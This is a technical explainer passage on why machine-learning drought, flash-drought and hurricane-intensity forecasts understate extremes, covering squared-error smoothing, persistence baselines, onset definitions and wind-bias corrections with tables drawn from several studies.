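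XGBoost's SPEI-3 forecasts did have a defect. Their correlation was 0.759 and their spread ratio only 0.689, so the departures they predicted were about 10% too small. Training on squared error does little to prevent this. The earlier formula for squared error can be rearranged as

mean squared error = 1 - r² + (s - r)²

where s is the spread ratio. A gap of 0.07 between s and r adds only 0.005 to the error. The Bi-LSTM had almost the same correlation, 0.760, with a spread ratio of 0.799. Its skill against persistence was 0.375 and XGBoost's was 0.373. But of 119 observed drought months, XGBoost forecast 33.8 and the Bi-LSTM 50.6. The Bi-LSTM also raised more false alarms, 26.8 against 15.2.

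The Bi-LSTM's hit rate of 43% is about as good as its correlation allows. For a normally distributed index and an r² of 0.6, an ideal forecaster that always issues the conditional mean catches 43% of droughts at -1 or below, with a false alarm ratio of 31%. The Bi-LSTM's false alarm ratio was 35%. The benchmark is rough because the test years were drier than normal. The same ideal forecaster caught only 14% of extreme droughts in the earlier example, so scoring all droughts at -1 or below together, as Ahnaf and Sarkar do, makes the forecasts of extreme drought look better than they are.

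In the worst month for each index, the observed drought was severe on the usual SPEI scale, but the average forecast was for moderate drought. In August 2022 the national average SPEI-3 was -1.90, and the average forecast a month earlier was -1.15. For SPEI-6 in the same month, the observed value was -1.72 and the forecast -1.24. The worst month for SPEI-12 was June 2023, with -1.82 observed and -1.37 forecast. Judging by the slopes, the SPEI-3 shortfall was typical, while those for SPEI-6 and SPEI-12 were larger than usual. Picking the worst months would tend to produce larger shortfalls.

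### The most skilful forecast that found no droughts

The compression grows with lead time. The table follows the chosen models from one to three months ahead.

| Index | Lead (months) | Observed droughts | Model hits | Model false alarms | Occurrence ratio | Persistence hits | Persistence false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEI-3 | 1 | 119 | 42.4 | 23.2 | 0.55 | 66 | 55 |
| SPEI-3 | 2 | 119 | 7.2 | 12.6 | 0.17 | 38 | 89 |
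| SPEI-3 | 3 | 119 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 22 | 112 |
| SPEI-6 | 1 | 156 | 111.4 | 25.2 | 0.88 | 120 | 42 |
| SPEI-6 | 2 | 156 | 79.0 | 30.6 | 0.70 | 91 | 76 |
| SPEI-6 | 3 | 156 | 56.2 | 23.6 | 0.51 | 70 | 101 |
| SPEI-12 | 1 | 204 | 165.2 | 20.8 | 0.91 | 174 | 33 |
| SPEI-12 | 2 | 204 | 130.2 | 14.0 | 0.71 | 159 | 51 |
| SPEI-12 | 3 | 204 | 96.4 | 14.0 | 0.54 | 146 | 67 |

Persistence detects more droughts than the models in every row because it repeats an observed value, which keeps the full spread of the index. As a result, it also gives more false alarms.

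XGBoost's forecasts of SPEI-3 three months ahead had a skill score of 0.439 against persistence, the highest in the study, but they detected none of the 119 drought months. Four of the five runs never forecast a drought in any division, and the fifth forecast only one, which did not occur.

The contradiction arises because persistence is a weak baseline at this lead time. By the earlier formula, a forecast with the full spread of the index but no correlation with the outcome has a squared error of twice the variance. Persistence comes close to this when the index has little correlation with its value three months earlier. Always forecasting the average has an error equal to the variance, so it scores about 0.5 against persistence. For SPEI-3 at three months, the error of persistence was 1.99 times the variance. Ahnaf and Sarkar calculate that a constant forecast, set at the test-period average,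 would have scored 0.497 and beaten every model in the study. Nobody could have known that average in advance, but the comparison shows that XGBoost's score of 0.439 is not evidence of predictive ability. XGBoost's skill score was -0.115 when measured against the average instead of persistence, which means it did worse than the constant forecast.

Persistence correctly forecast 22 droughts at that lead time, but this is not evidence of predictability either. It issued 134 drought forecasts, and about 21% of the test months were drought months, so the same number of forecasts placed at random would have been right about 28 times.

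The cause is how the index is calculated. An SPEI-3 value for August sums the water balance of June, July and August. A forecast made at the end of June can use observed data for one of those months, but one made at the end of May has none. Ahnaf and Sarkar found that rainfall correlated at 0.51 with SPEI-3 one month later and 0.54 two months later, but only 0.06 three months later. For SPEI-6, the correlation stayed between 0.38 and 0.45 for five months and then fell to 0.07. A forecaster can therefore work out how far ahead such a forecast will be useful before training any model, by comparing the lead time with the window length.

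SPEI-6 performed best because its forecasts overlapped the window at all three lead times. They beat persistence in squared error at each lead time and raised far fewer false alarms. SPEI-12 forecasts also overlap the window, but the index changes so slowly that persistence is hard to beat. At three months, the skill of the model chosen for SPEI-12 ranged from -0.70 to +0.17 over the five seeds, so a single training run could have shown it doing either better or worse than persistence.

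For a user who should act when the probability of drought reaches 10%, a forecast that never predicts drought is worse than no forecast. The base rate of drought on this index is about 16%, so without a forecast this user should protect against drought every month. If they followed XGBoost's forecast, which never predicts drought, they would never protect against it.

All these scores use ERA5 as the truth. When Ahnaf and Sarkar scored the one-month forecasts for 2019 to 2022 against an index based on rain gauges, hit rates fell from 37% to 27% for SPEI-3 and from 78% to 64% for SPEI-6. Persistence's hit rates also fell, from 58% to 48% and from 78% to 60%. Some droughts that the gauges recorded were missing from the models' training data.

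### Drought Monitor categories in the United States

*DroughtCast*, from 2021, puts the Drought Monitor on the same scale of 0 to 5 and forecasts a number on it. Because D3 and D4 were so rare in the training maps, its developers round any forecast between 3 and 5 up to the next whole number. An output of 3.1 becomes D3 and an output of 4.1 becomes D4, where ordinary rounding would require 3.5 and 4.5. They report that this improved results in both training and test data. Even with the boundaries lowered by half a category, the forecasts for the held-out years still had too little D3 and D4.

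Li, Chang and Sherman (2025), in *Forecasting Drought Using Machine Learning in California*, used the same scale and design, with 12 weeks of forecasts from 30 weeks of data, for the state's 58 counties. They trained on 2000 to 2014, tested on 2017 to 2020, and gave an unusually clear breakdown of the XGBoost forecasts by actual category.

| Actual category | Number of forecasts | Correct category | Share of errors that were too low |
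|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62,868 | 82.6% | below 0.1% |
| D0 | 27,792 | 63.1% | 74% |
| D1 | 20,118 | 61.0% | 89% |
| D2 | 11,363 | 65.6% | 97% |
| D3 | 1,747 | 22.9% | 100% |

Accuracy was about the same from D0 to D2 but fell sharply at D3 (extreme drought). Of 1,747 forecasts for D3 weeks, 1,347 were too mild and none were too severe. The test years contained no D4 weeks.

Part of the pattern in the last column comes from the scale itself. When the observed category is near the bottom, a forecast can hardly be too low, since there is nothing below "none". When it is near the top, a forecast has little room to be too high. The table also groups forecasts by what happened, so even an ideal forecaster would show the same tendency. The table shows how seldom the forecasts reached D3, but not how much of that a better model could have avoided.

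Li and colleagues also tested whether the models could separate D2 or worse from everything milder. These severe cases made up 10.6% of the test cases. The occurrence ratio is the hit rate divided by the precision (the share of severe forecasts that were right).

| Model | Hit rate | Precision | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the past 30 weeks | 53% | 86% | 0.62 |
| Random forest | 63% | 92% | 0.68 |
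| XGBoost | 69% | 90% | 0.77 |
| CNN | 71% | 82% | 0.87 |
| LSTM | 75% | 89% | 0.84 |

Every model forecast severe drought too seldom, though most were right when they did forecast it. The LSTM, a neural network that retains information from earlier weeks, did best overall. It was trained to minimise absolute error, which in principle favours predicting the median, but it still found more severe droughts than XGBoost. The baseline is weaker than true persistence because it averages 30 weeks instead of repeating the latest week's value.

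The LSTM also did worse in counties where severe drought was rare. Li and colleagues scored each county with a macro F1, the average of one score for severe drought weeks and one for all other weeks, each combining hit rate and precision. In counties where severe drought made up less than 0.7% of cases, the LSTM scored about 0.5. A model that never forecast severe drought there would get the same score, because it would get nearly 1 for the ordinary weeks and 0 for the severe ones. Across counties, the score correlated at 0.68 with the share of severe drought. Rarity may not be the whole explanation, since the LSTM also did better where drought was steadier, and long droughts are both common and easy to predict.

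### Low rivers

The US Geological Survey's river models show the same decline with severity. Hammond and colleagues trained them to forecast the median percentile of flow, so a forecast falls below the 10th percentile, the threshold for severe drought, only when the model gives such a low flow at least a 50% chance. From a base rate of 10%, this takes evidence that raises the odds ninefold. For extreme drought, at the 5th percentile, the odds must rise nineteenfold.

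Hammond and colleagues score the categories with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a forecaster who does no better than chance. A forecaster who never predicts drought scores 0, and the river forecasts in the earlier example, which are 94% accurate, score 0.63.

Every model scored best for moderate drought and worst for extreme drought. The best machine-learning model, an LSTM, gave useful forecasts of severe drought up to four weeks ahead, but it beat persistence at the typical gauge only one or two weeks ahead. Persistence had some value at nine weeks, even for extreme drought. As lead time increased, every model except persistence forecast fewer droughts, although flows were below the 10th percentile in about 11% of test weeks.

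Even a good model can score lower on rarer categories. For a normally distributed index, an ideal forecaster with an r² of 0.6 has a kappa of about 0.47 for values of -1 or below and about 0.22 for values of -2 or below, although it uses the same information in both cases.

The best LSTM was trained only on weeks when the flow turned out to be below the 30th percentile. It missed fewer droughts at long lead times than the LSTM trained on every week. It also predicted percentiles most accurately in a comparison restricted to weeks of low flow, but that comparison selects weeks by their outcome, which favours a model that always predicts low flow. For severe drought, it still had higher kappa scores than the other machine-learning models, and those scores cover all weeks, so at least part of the gain was real.

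The models also produced a 90% prediction interval, a range that should contain the observed flow nine times in ten. For models trained on all weeks, the intervals mostly contained 50% to 80% of observed flows during drought, 50% or less of the most extreme flows, and nearly all flows near the middle of the range. Some of the shortfall during drought is probably overconfidence, but intervals can miss many drought flows without it. A forecaster with no information would always give the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which is correct 90% of the time but misses every flow in the lowest 5%.

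For most models the intervals were wide, spanning 41 to 54 percentile points one week ahead and 69 to 79 points at 13 weeks. Hammond and colleagues note that the intervals often straddle the drought boundary and so give little indication of whether a drought will begin. They can still help a user who would act on a low probability of drought. The model forecasts a 5% chance that flow will fall below the lower end of the interval. If that lower end is under the drought boundary, the forecast chance of drought is at least 5%, even when the median forecast shows no drought.

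## Why sudden drought onset is missed

Current soil moisture is often enough to predict whether an area will be in drought next month. Predicting the start of a drought is harder because it depends on when the rain stops and the heat arrives. Uncertainty about this timing flattens a forecast, so a forecaster could know exactly how dry the soil will end up and still never predict a sudden drop in soil moisture.

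### A sharp fall in one of four weeks

Suppose a county's soil moisture is at its 50th percentile and will drop to the 10th percentile during one of the next four weeks, each equally likely. A sudden onset here means a fall of at least 20 percentile points in one week.

| | Now | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Largest weekly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall comes in week 1 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
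| Fall comes in week 2 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Fall comes in week 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Fall comes in week 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Average of the four | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The average of the four possible futures reaches the right final value, but it falls only a quarter as fast as any of them, so it never meets the criterion for sudden onset, which all four meet. The average is still the best forecast under squared error, because squared error scores each week separately, regardless of whether the weeks together form a path that could happen.

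If there is a 60% chance of no onset and a 10% chance of onset in each of the four weeks, the average becomes 46, 42, 38 and 34. It shows gradual drying that never reaches drought, despite a 40% chance of a sudden drought. In general, the average falls each week by the size of the drop multiplied by the chance of onset that week. When the real drop is 40 points, the average can fall 20 points in a week only if the chance of onset that week is at least 50%.

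A model trained on absolute error can still miss a sudden onset. Its best forecast is the median, which stays at 50 until the chance that the drop has already happened reaches one-half. If an onset is certain, the median falls suddenly around the second week. If there is a 60% chance of no onset, the median stays at 50 for all four weeks.

An ensemble can preserve the sudden fall if each member is a complete path. The forecaster applies the onset criterion to every member and counts how many meet it, which in this example gives the correct 40%. Averaging the members first would flatten the fall again. The same applies to any sudden change with uncertain timing, including the rapid strengthening of hurricanes. *Subseasonal Forecast Skill of Evaporative Demand, Soil Moisture, and Flash Drought Onset* (Lesinger, Tian and Wang, 2024) classified drought onset for each of the 11 members of a US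 ensemble and also for the ensemble's average.

### Why forecasting little change scores well

Flash drought forecasts usually target root-zone soil moisture, the water in roughly the top metre of soil. It changes slowly, so the latest value is already a good forecast. Suppose soil moisture is expressed as a departure from normal with a variance of 1, and ρ is the correlation between its current value and its value at the time being forecast. By the earlier formula, persistence (forecasting no change) has a mean squared error of 2 × (1 - ρ). Always forecasting normal has an error of 1, so persistence is more accurate whenever ρ is above 0.5. When ρ is 0.95, persistence has an error of only 0.10 and accounts for 90% of the variation in soil moisture, but it accounts for none of the variation in how soil moisture changes, which is what matters for onset. At the same ρ, the best forecast from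 the current value alone, a slight drift back to normal, has an error just 2.5% lower than that of persistence.

In *Improving Subseasonal Soil Moisture and Evaporative Stress Index Forecasts through Machine Learning*, Lorenz, Otkin and colleagues (2024) call the forecast skill that comes from persistence "trivial". They recommend forecasting the change in a variable when the correlation between its current and future values is above 0.5, and its departure from normal when the correlation is below 0.5. This choice can reverse which regions appear to have good forecasts. Soil moisture is more persistent in the US Corn Belt than anywhere else in their study area, so its level is easy to forecast there, but its changes are hard to forecast because they depend mostly on future weather.

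A model can also beat persistence without forecasting a single onset. Suppose soil moisture usually changes by 0.2 over the forecast period, but by 1.5 in the 2% of cases when a flash drought begins. Persistence then has an average absolute error of 0.226. A model that cuts the error in ordinary cases by a quarter, but does no better than persistence at onsets, has an average error of 0.177, which gives it a skill of 22% against persistence.

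Many developers now use a residual formulation, in which the model predicts the change from the last observed state and they add that state back to get the forecast. A model that outputs zero everywhere reproduces persistence, so training starts from a strong baseline and the model has only to learn departures from it. The best possible forecast stays the same, because the last state is known and the conditional mean or median of the change is that of the level minus the last state. The residual formulation therefore makes a good forecast easier to learn but doesn't remove the flattening caused by uncertain timing. The Bangladesh models, for example, predicted monthly changes that varied only about 0.6 times as much as the real ones.

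### Europe: dry soil forecast well, onset hardly at all

Otero, Özer and colleagues (2026) present a neural network called SMCast in *Skillful Data-Driven Subseasonal Soil Moisture Forecasting*. It uses 90 days of daily weather and soil data from ERA5 to forecast soil moisture across Europe for each of the next ten five-day periods. They trained it on 1980 to 2015 and tested it on 2021 and 2022, which included the severe European drought of 2022. The table gives average absolute errors over the first 45 days, in cubic metres of water per cubic metre of soil.

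| Forecast | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Seasonal average | 0.0358 |
| ECMWF physics-based forecast, bias-corrected | 0.0197 |
| SMCast, predicting the level directly | 0.0183 |
| Persistence | 0.0172 |
| SMCast, predicting the change | 0.0134 |

With the residual formulation, SMCast had a skill of 22% against persistence. The same network without it did worse than persistence overall, mainly because it performed poorly in the first 15 days.

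The network's gain over persistence nearly vanished when Otero and colleagues had it predict standardized departures from the seasonal normal instead of the amount of water. Its skill over all ten periods was 15.1% for the amount of water and -0.2% for the departures. They suggest that standardizing removes information the network could use. Another possible reason is that persistence of the amount of water ignores the seasons, so a model can beat it partly by learning that soil usually dries out in early summer. Persistence of the departures already includes the seasonal cycle, so it is harder to beat.

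SMCast was good at forecasting dry soil, defined as soil moisture below the 20th percentile for the place and time of year. For the first five days, it had a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm ratio of 11%. At 41 to 45 days, the hit rate was 59% and the false alarm ratio was 32%, which together imply that it forecast dry soil about 87% as often as it occurred. The corrected ECMWF forecast had more false alarms at every lead time.

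Onset was much harder to forecast. Otero and colleagues counted a flash drought when soil moisture fell from above the 40th percentile to below the 20th, at more than 5 percentile points per five-day period, sustained for at least four periods. They scored the forecasts with the critical success index, the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. The river forecasts in the earlier example, with 6 hits, 4 misses and 2 false alarms, would score 0.50.

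| Days ahead | SMCast: critical success index | SMCast: false alarm ratio | ECMWF: critical success index | ECMWF: false alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 25 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 31 to 35 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 41 to 45 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The hit rate H follows from the critical success index C and the false alarm ratio F:

1 ÷ H = 1 ÷ C - 1 ÷ (1 - F) + 1

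For SMCast this gives a hit rate of 5% to 6% and an occurrence ratio of about one-third, meaning it forecast roughly one onset for every three that occurred. Four out of five of those forecasts were wrong. The ECMWF forecast at 41 to 45 days had an occurrence ratio of roughly 0.9, but more than nine in ten of the onsets it forecast were false alarms. These derived figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

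The two systems fail in different ways, probably because of their design. SMCast minimizes absolute error, so it forecasts soil moisture below the 20th percentile only when it estimates at least a 50% chance of that happening. Few onsets are that likely weeks ahead. The ECMWF forecast in this comparison is the average of 50 ensemble members, and averaging also flattens sudden falls. Otero and colleagues then matched the forecast's range of values to the range in ERA5, which can restore the size of the swings but can't correct their timing. They did not report onset scores for individual members, so the comparison shows that the average misses onsets but leaves open whether the ensemble contains any warning of them.

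The test has 318,618 onset cases, each of which is one map square on one forecast date. Neighbouring squares and successive dates share the same droughts, and the two test years contain few independent droughts.

Otero and colleagues also trained a version of SMCast that forecasts eleven quantiles for each five-day period. Its probabilities of dry soil closely matched the observed frequencies. By comparison, when the corrected ECMWF ensemble gave a 90% chance of dry soil, the soil was dry only about 63% of the time. Otero and colleagues stress that these probabilities are for dry soil, not for the start of a flash drought. Separate quantiles for each period don't show which values belong to the same soil-moisture path over time, so a reader can't tell a slow decline from a sudden one.

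### Africa: the right place and time, too weak a drought

Edris, McGovern and Hickey (2026), in *Prediction of Drought and Flash Drought in Africa at the Seasonal-to-Subseasonal Scale*, trained a neural network called DroughtFormer on global data with a squared-error loss and tested its forecasts for Africa in 2020 and 2021. It forecasts weather, soil moisture and vegetation up to 90 days ahead, one day at a time, using each day's forecast as input for the next.

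The model did well on a slow drought in eastern Africa, where the rains of March and April 2021 failed. In a forecast started on 15 January 2021, it predicted dry soil more than 60 days ahead, in about the right places and at about the right time. However, it underestimated how dry the soil would be and did not forecast the shortage of rain.

The weakness was clearer in flash droughts, which are defined by a rapid loss of moisture. Edris and colleagues found that DroughtFormer forecast this loss poorly because it underestimated how far surface soil moisture, evaporation and one of the vegetation indices departed from normal. Forecasts that started while a drought was already intensifying could underestimate the intensification, with errors at lead times from 2 to 30 days. The model did not beat a persistence forecast for an index of evaporative stress, which compares actual evaporation with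 the amount the air could draw out.

A large part of DroughtFormer's high correlation with the truth comes from the seasons. The correlation was 0.94 or more for surface soil moisture at every lead time reported, up to 90 days, but a forecast that repeated the seasonal average also scored 0.94 for the soil layer between 40 and 100 centimetres. The average error for surface soil moisture rose from 2.77 kilograms per square metre at one day ahead to 3.52 at ten days, then stayed at about 3.4 to 3.5 out to 90 days. Errors level off like this when a forecast has settled near the seasonal average.

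Scaling up DroughtFormer's forecast departures from normal would increase its squared error. The departures were weaker than the real ones but still too strong for how well they matched reality, so the model needed a stronger signal. Edris and colleagues report the ratio of the actual correlation to the correlation implied by the size of the forecast departures. It was below 1 for every variable, which they interpret as the model being both overconfident and too uniform. By their formula, though, the ratio is below 1 only when forecasts vary more than those of an ideal forecaster with the same correlation. They also tried absolute error and a compromise between absolute and squared error, hoping to forecast extremes better, but neither gave a significant improvement.

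### What counts as a flash drought

Published results differ partly because researchers define flash drought differently. *Making sense of flash drought* (Lisonbee, Woloszyn and Skumanich, 2021) traces the term in the research literature to 2002. It counts 29 general descriptions and 20 papers with measurable criteria that had appeared by 2020. Three recent forecasting studies all base their definitions on the 40th and 20th percentiles of soil moisture but differ in the details.

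| Study | Required fall | Speed | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otero and colleagues | Above 40th to below 20th | More than 5 points per five days | Sustained for at least 20 days |
| Zhao and colleagues | Below 40th to 20th or lower | More than 5 points per week | Whole event lasts one to three months |
| Lesinger and colleagues | Above 40th to below 20th | Within three weeks | Drought lasts at least two weeks |

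The middle row refers to *Deep learning for flash drought forecasting and interpretation* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a US forecasting model called IT-Drought. Suppose soil moisture falls steadily from the 41st percentile to the 19th in four weeks and stays there for another month. Zhao and colleagues would count this as a flash drought because it falls 5.5 points a week. Otero and colleagues would not, because it falls only about 4 points per five days, and neither would Lesinger and colleagues, because it takes more than three weeks. If a model forecast the same fall in 20 days instead of 28, the forecast would be a hit under the definition of Zhao and colleagues and a false alarm under the other two. Lesinger and colleagues also use a stricter version, from above the 30th percentile to below the 10th, to pick out more damaging events.

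All three definitions are less strict than the one-week criterion in the worked example. When onset was certain in that example, the average forecast fell 10 points a week, fast enough to meet all three. When there was a 60% chance of no onset, it never fell below the 34th percentile and would meet none of them. The chance of onset would have to be above 75% for the average to drop below the 20th percentile within those four weeks. Under these definitions, uncertainty about whether onset will occur can therefore make the average forecast worse than uncertainty about which week it will occur.

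IT-Drought uses a year of daily data to forecast soil moisture for the next 46 days. On average across the contiguous United States, its soil moisture forecasts were skilful for up to 42 days, meaning their correlation with observed departures from normal was above 0.5. But when Zhao and colleagues scored its flash drought forecasts with F1, which combines hit rate and precision, the score stayed above 0.5 for only 11 days and dropped below 0.30 after three weeks. Five physics-based systems had F1 scores below 0.32 at every lead time.

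To score a five-day lead time, for example, Zhao and colleagues joined all the forecasts made five days ahead into one series and looked for flash droughts in it. Each forecast starts from newly observed soil moisture, so by the end of a three-week decline the model has already seen most of it. IT-Drought's F1 of about 0.83 at one day therefore measures how well it tracks a drought that is already developing. Otero and colleagues instead required a single forecast to contain the whole decline. SMCast's critical success index of 0.04 at 21 to 25 days converts to an F1 of about 0.08, compared with just under 0.30 for IT-Drought at three weeks. Because the scoring methods differ, this gap is weak evidence of which network is better. Otero and colleagues also cite a study over China by Yang and colleagues that used their onset criterion and reported a hit rate of 71%, but only five days ahead.

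The two studies also convert soil moisture to percentiles differently. Zhao and colleagues rank each system's values against that system's own record, which makes values below the 20th percentile about as common in the forecasts as in the observations. This may be why IT-Drought forecast about as many flash droughts as occurred over the first ten days. Its hit rate fell from 84% to 54%, staying close to the share of its forecasts that were right, which fell from 83% to 55%. Otero and colleagues rank SMCast's values against the ERA5 record, so any narrowing of the range of forecast values reduces the number of onsets forecast.

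Some drought indices can't be forecast in full because they depend on conditions beyond the end of the forecast. The Flash Drought Intensity Index combines the speed of onset with the severity of the drought over up to 90 days afterwards, but SMCast forecasts only 50 days. Otero and colleagues attribute its near-zero detection scores on this index mainly to that mismatch.

Flash droughts can also be identified with indicators other than soil moisture. *Detecting flash drought events to inform adaptive water management* compares six flash drought indicators over 41 years of daily US data, and the timing of events differed substantially among them. Otkin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that the frequency and severity of US flash droughts depended on the indicator, the season and the region.

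Even when studies use the same definition and indicator, their records of what happened can differ. Few places measure root-zone soil moisture directly, so studies rely on reanalyses and land models. Lesinger and colleagues compared one US forecast system with three such datasets. In the first week of the forecast, its correlation with soil moisture departures from normal differed by 0.15 to 0.50 depending on the dataset, and was highest for the reanalysis that supplied the system's starting conditions.

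### Missing weather and missing skill

Soil moisture four weeks from now depends on how wet the soil is today and on the rain, heat and sunshine in between. Lorenz and colleagues measured how much each contributes in the central United States. They predicted the change over 15 and 28 days from current and past land conditions and the output of ECMWF's physics-based weather forecasts. Almost all the gains from more data and better methods came from using the land conditions more effectively. The gains were mainly in forecasts of soil getting wetter, especially when it was already dry, so better methods helped to forecast the end of a drought more than its beginning.

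They then replaced the forecast rain and air dryness with the observed values, and the explained share of the variation in soil moisture change rose to over 90%. Once the weather is known, the soil's response is largely predictable. Missing a drought three weeks ahead therefore doesn't show a flaw in the model if the rain that would decide it could not be forecast. In the evaluation by Lesinger and colleagues, the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal rainfall was 0.25 to 0.65 in the first week but 0 to 0.15 in weeks three and four. A correlation of 0.15 leaves about 98% of the variation in rainfall unexplained.

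Those figures describe current forecast systems, and Lorenz and colleagues point out that better weather forecasts could still bring large gains if today's models are well short of the limit. Some evidence suggests that forecasters aren't using all the available information. Lesinger and Tian (2024), in *Converging Deep Learning and Numerical Prediction*, combined deep learning with physics-based forecasts and predicted flash droughts significantly better than either the physics-based forecasts or deep learning trained on reanalysis alone. In Europe, SMCast's error fell by 27% when it predicted the change instead of the level from the same data, so at least that much of the original error was avoidable.

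DroughtFormer's trouble with droughts already under way also looks more like a defect than a limit of predictability. A forecast that starts while a drought is intensifying includes the recent drying in its starting data, and soil tends to keep drying until it rains. Zhao and colleagues traced IT-Drought's forecasts back to their inputs and found that recent soil moisture mattered about ten times as much as any weather variable during onset, with an influence that lasted 16 days on average. Limited predictability is therefore a much weaker explanation for missing a drought two days ahead, after a week of rapid drying, than for missing it 30 days ahead.

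How far ahead a flash drought can be forecast also varies with the forecast's starting date. Lorenz and colleagues cite work by DeAngelis and colleagues on the 2012 flash drought in the central United States, which came from chance variations in the weather rather than unusual sea temperatures. Forecasts of it had skill for about two weeks, but those from a few starting dates had skill three to four weeks ahead.

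## Why AI weather models miss rapidly strengthening hurricanes

Rapid strengthening in a hurricane is as hard to time as the sudden start of a drought, and this uncertainty flattens the forecast in the same way. Many global AI weather models also give a hurricane the winds of a tropical storm, even when they predict its position almost exactly.

### Good tracks, poor winds

After every season, the National Hurricane Center checks the accuracy of its forecasts and of the models its staff consult. The table gives average errors for 48-hour forecasts in 2025, taken from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The baseline combines persistence with the typical behaviour of past storms.

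| Forecast | Atlantic track (nautical miles) | Atlantic wind (knots) | Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific wind (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 49.2 | 13.1 | 41.1 | 10.3 |
| Google DeepMind cyclone model | 41.4 | 12.3 | 38.7 | 11.5 |
| ECMWF physics-based global model | 65.2 | 24.3 | 54.0 | 18.6 |
| Baseline | 191.0 | 22.9 | 149.0 | 16.8 |

ECMWF's physics-based model had about a third of the baseline's track error, but its wind forecasts were worse than the baseline, so the gap between track and wind accuracy predates AI models. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, has the same gap. Its 2025 tracks were better than the official ones, but its wind forecasts had basically no skill, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The DeepMind model is an exception because its developers trained it specifically on cyclones.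 Researchers call it FNV3, and the version in the center's reports is GDMI.

A hurricane's track is easier to forecast than its strength because broad air currents steer the storm, and a coarse global model can represent those well. Its strength depends on its compact core. Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues (2026), in *TCBench*, list some of the factors that affect strength: the energy the storm can draw from the ocean, winds that change with height and let dry air in, cold water welling up beneath the storm, and the behaviour of the ring of cloud around the eye. Most AI weather models forecast only the atmosphere, so they have no direct information about the changing ocean.

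### Where the strongest winds are lost

These models usually have a grid spacing of 0.25 degrees, or 15 nautical miles (28 km) from north to south. On 27 October 2025 Hurricane Melissa had winds of 145 knots around an eye only 10 nautical miles wide, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025). The whole eye would fit inside one grid square. If a third of a square had winds of 145 knots, a third 90 and a third 20, the average speed would be 85 knots. The grid value could be even lower, because models store wind as east-west and north-south parts, and winds on opposite sides of the eye blow in opposite directions and partly cancel.

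The training data have the same weakness, because ERA5 understates the maximum winds of cyclones. Finer data can be too weak as well. *DaYu-TC* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the current weather, on a 0.1-degree grid. On the fifth day of the forecast examined for Typhoon Koinu in October 2023, the analysis for that day had maximum winds about 27 knots below the observed value.

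Training on squared error then blurs the remaining detail. In *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the others by training three versions of a model close to AIFS. Such models forecast six hours at a time and use each forecast as the input to the next.

- One version learned only from ERA5, six hours at a time. Its storms were too weak from 12 hours onwards.
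- Another had further training on ECMWF's operational analyses, still six hours at a time. It kept most of the improvement in tracks, and beyond 36 hours it forecast central pressure better than ECMWF's physics-based model.
- A third had the same further training with "rollout", meaning that the developers ran it forward for up to 72 hours and penalized its average error along the way. It had good tracks, but its storms were far too weak.

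The last two versions had nearly the same design and data, so the rollout caused the difference between them. Forecasts three days ahead are much more uncertain than forecasts six hours ahead, so penalizing their errors smooths the model's forecasts more. For Cyclone Mocha, which struck Myanmar in May 2023, the four-day forecast of central pressure was 971 hectopascals with rollout and 946 without, against an observed 944 (lower pressure means a stronger storm). Developers use rollout because the version without it was less accurate on the large-scale pressure pattern over the northern hemisphere.

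These comparisons use central pressure, which a coarse grid represents better than peak wind. A model can therefore get the pressure about right and still forecast winds that are too weak.

Some newer AI models don't have the squared-error problem, because their developers train them to produce ensembles of realistic outcomes. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. FGN, a DeepMind model, forecast the storm's location better than the ECMWF ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. It also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately.

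The predicted winds were still too weak. Averaging the maps did not cause the shortfall, because Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest wind in each ensemble member before averaging. Part of the shortfall could come from choosing only storms that became hurricanes, since most forecasts began before the storms were that strong. But the physics-based ensemble was tested on the same storms, and its bias stayed within 10%. Two of the AI models were trained further on ECMWF's operational analyses, yet their winds stayed closer to ERA5's than to the analyses'. This suggests that ERA5 still influenced them, although Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the resemblance doesn't prove it.

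The models reproduced the link between wind and pressure. Across FGN's forecasts, the rank correlation between the two was -0.83, compared with -0.88 in the analyses. The models seem to have learned the structure of cyclones but to have the scale of the winds wrong, and a correction might remove that error.

### Correcting the winds: AIFS-TC

In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) tested such a correction to AIFS on 70 storms from 2025, at lead times from 12 hours to seven days. The table gives the average error in maximum wind, in knots. Negative values mean the forecasts were too weak on average.

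| Cases in 2025 | Raw AIFS | AIFS-TC (corrected) | FNV3 | Official forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All storms worldwide | -28.8 | -1.9 | -4.2 | not issued |
| North Atlantic and eastern Pacific | -35.3 | -3.2 | -4.5 | +0.6 |
| Rapid intensification, same two basins | -71.1 | -19.5 | -23.0 | -19.7 |

The raw model's mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of each error, was 28.9 knots worldwide. That is almost exactly the size of its bias, so practically every error had the same sign. The arithmetic follows from splitting the errors into those above and below zero:

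average overprediction = (mean absolute error + bias) ÷ 2

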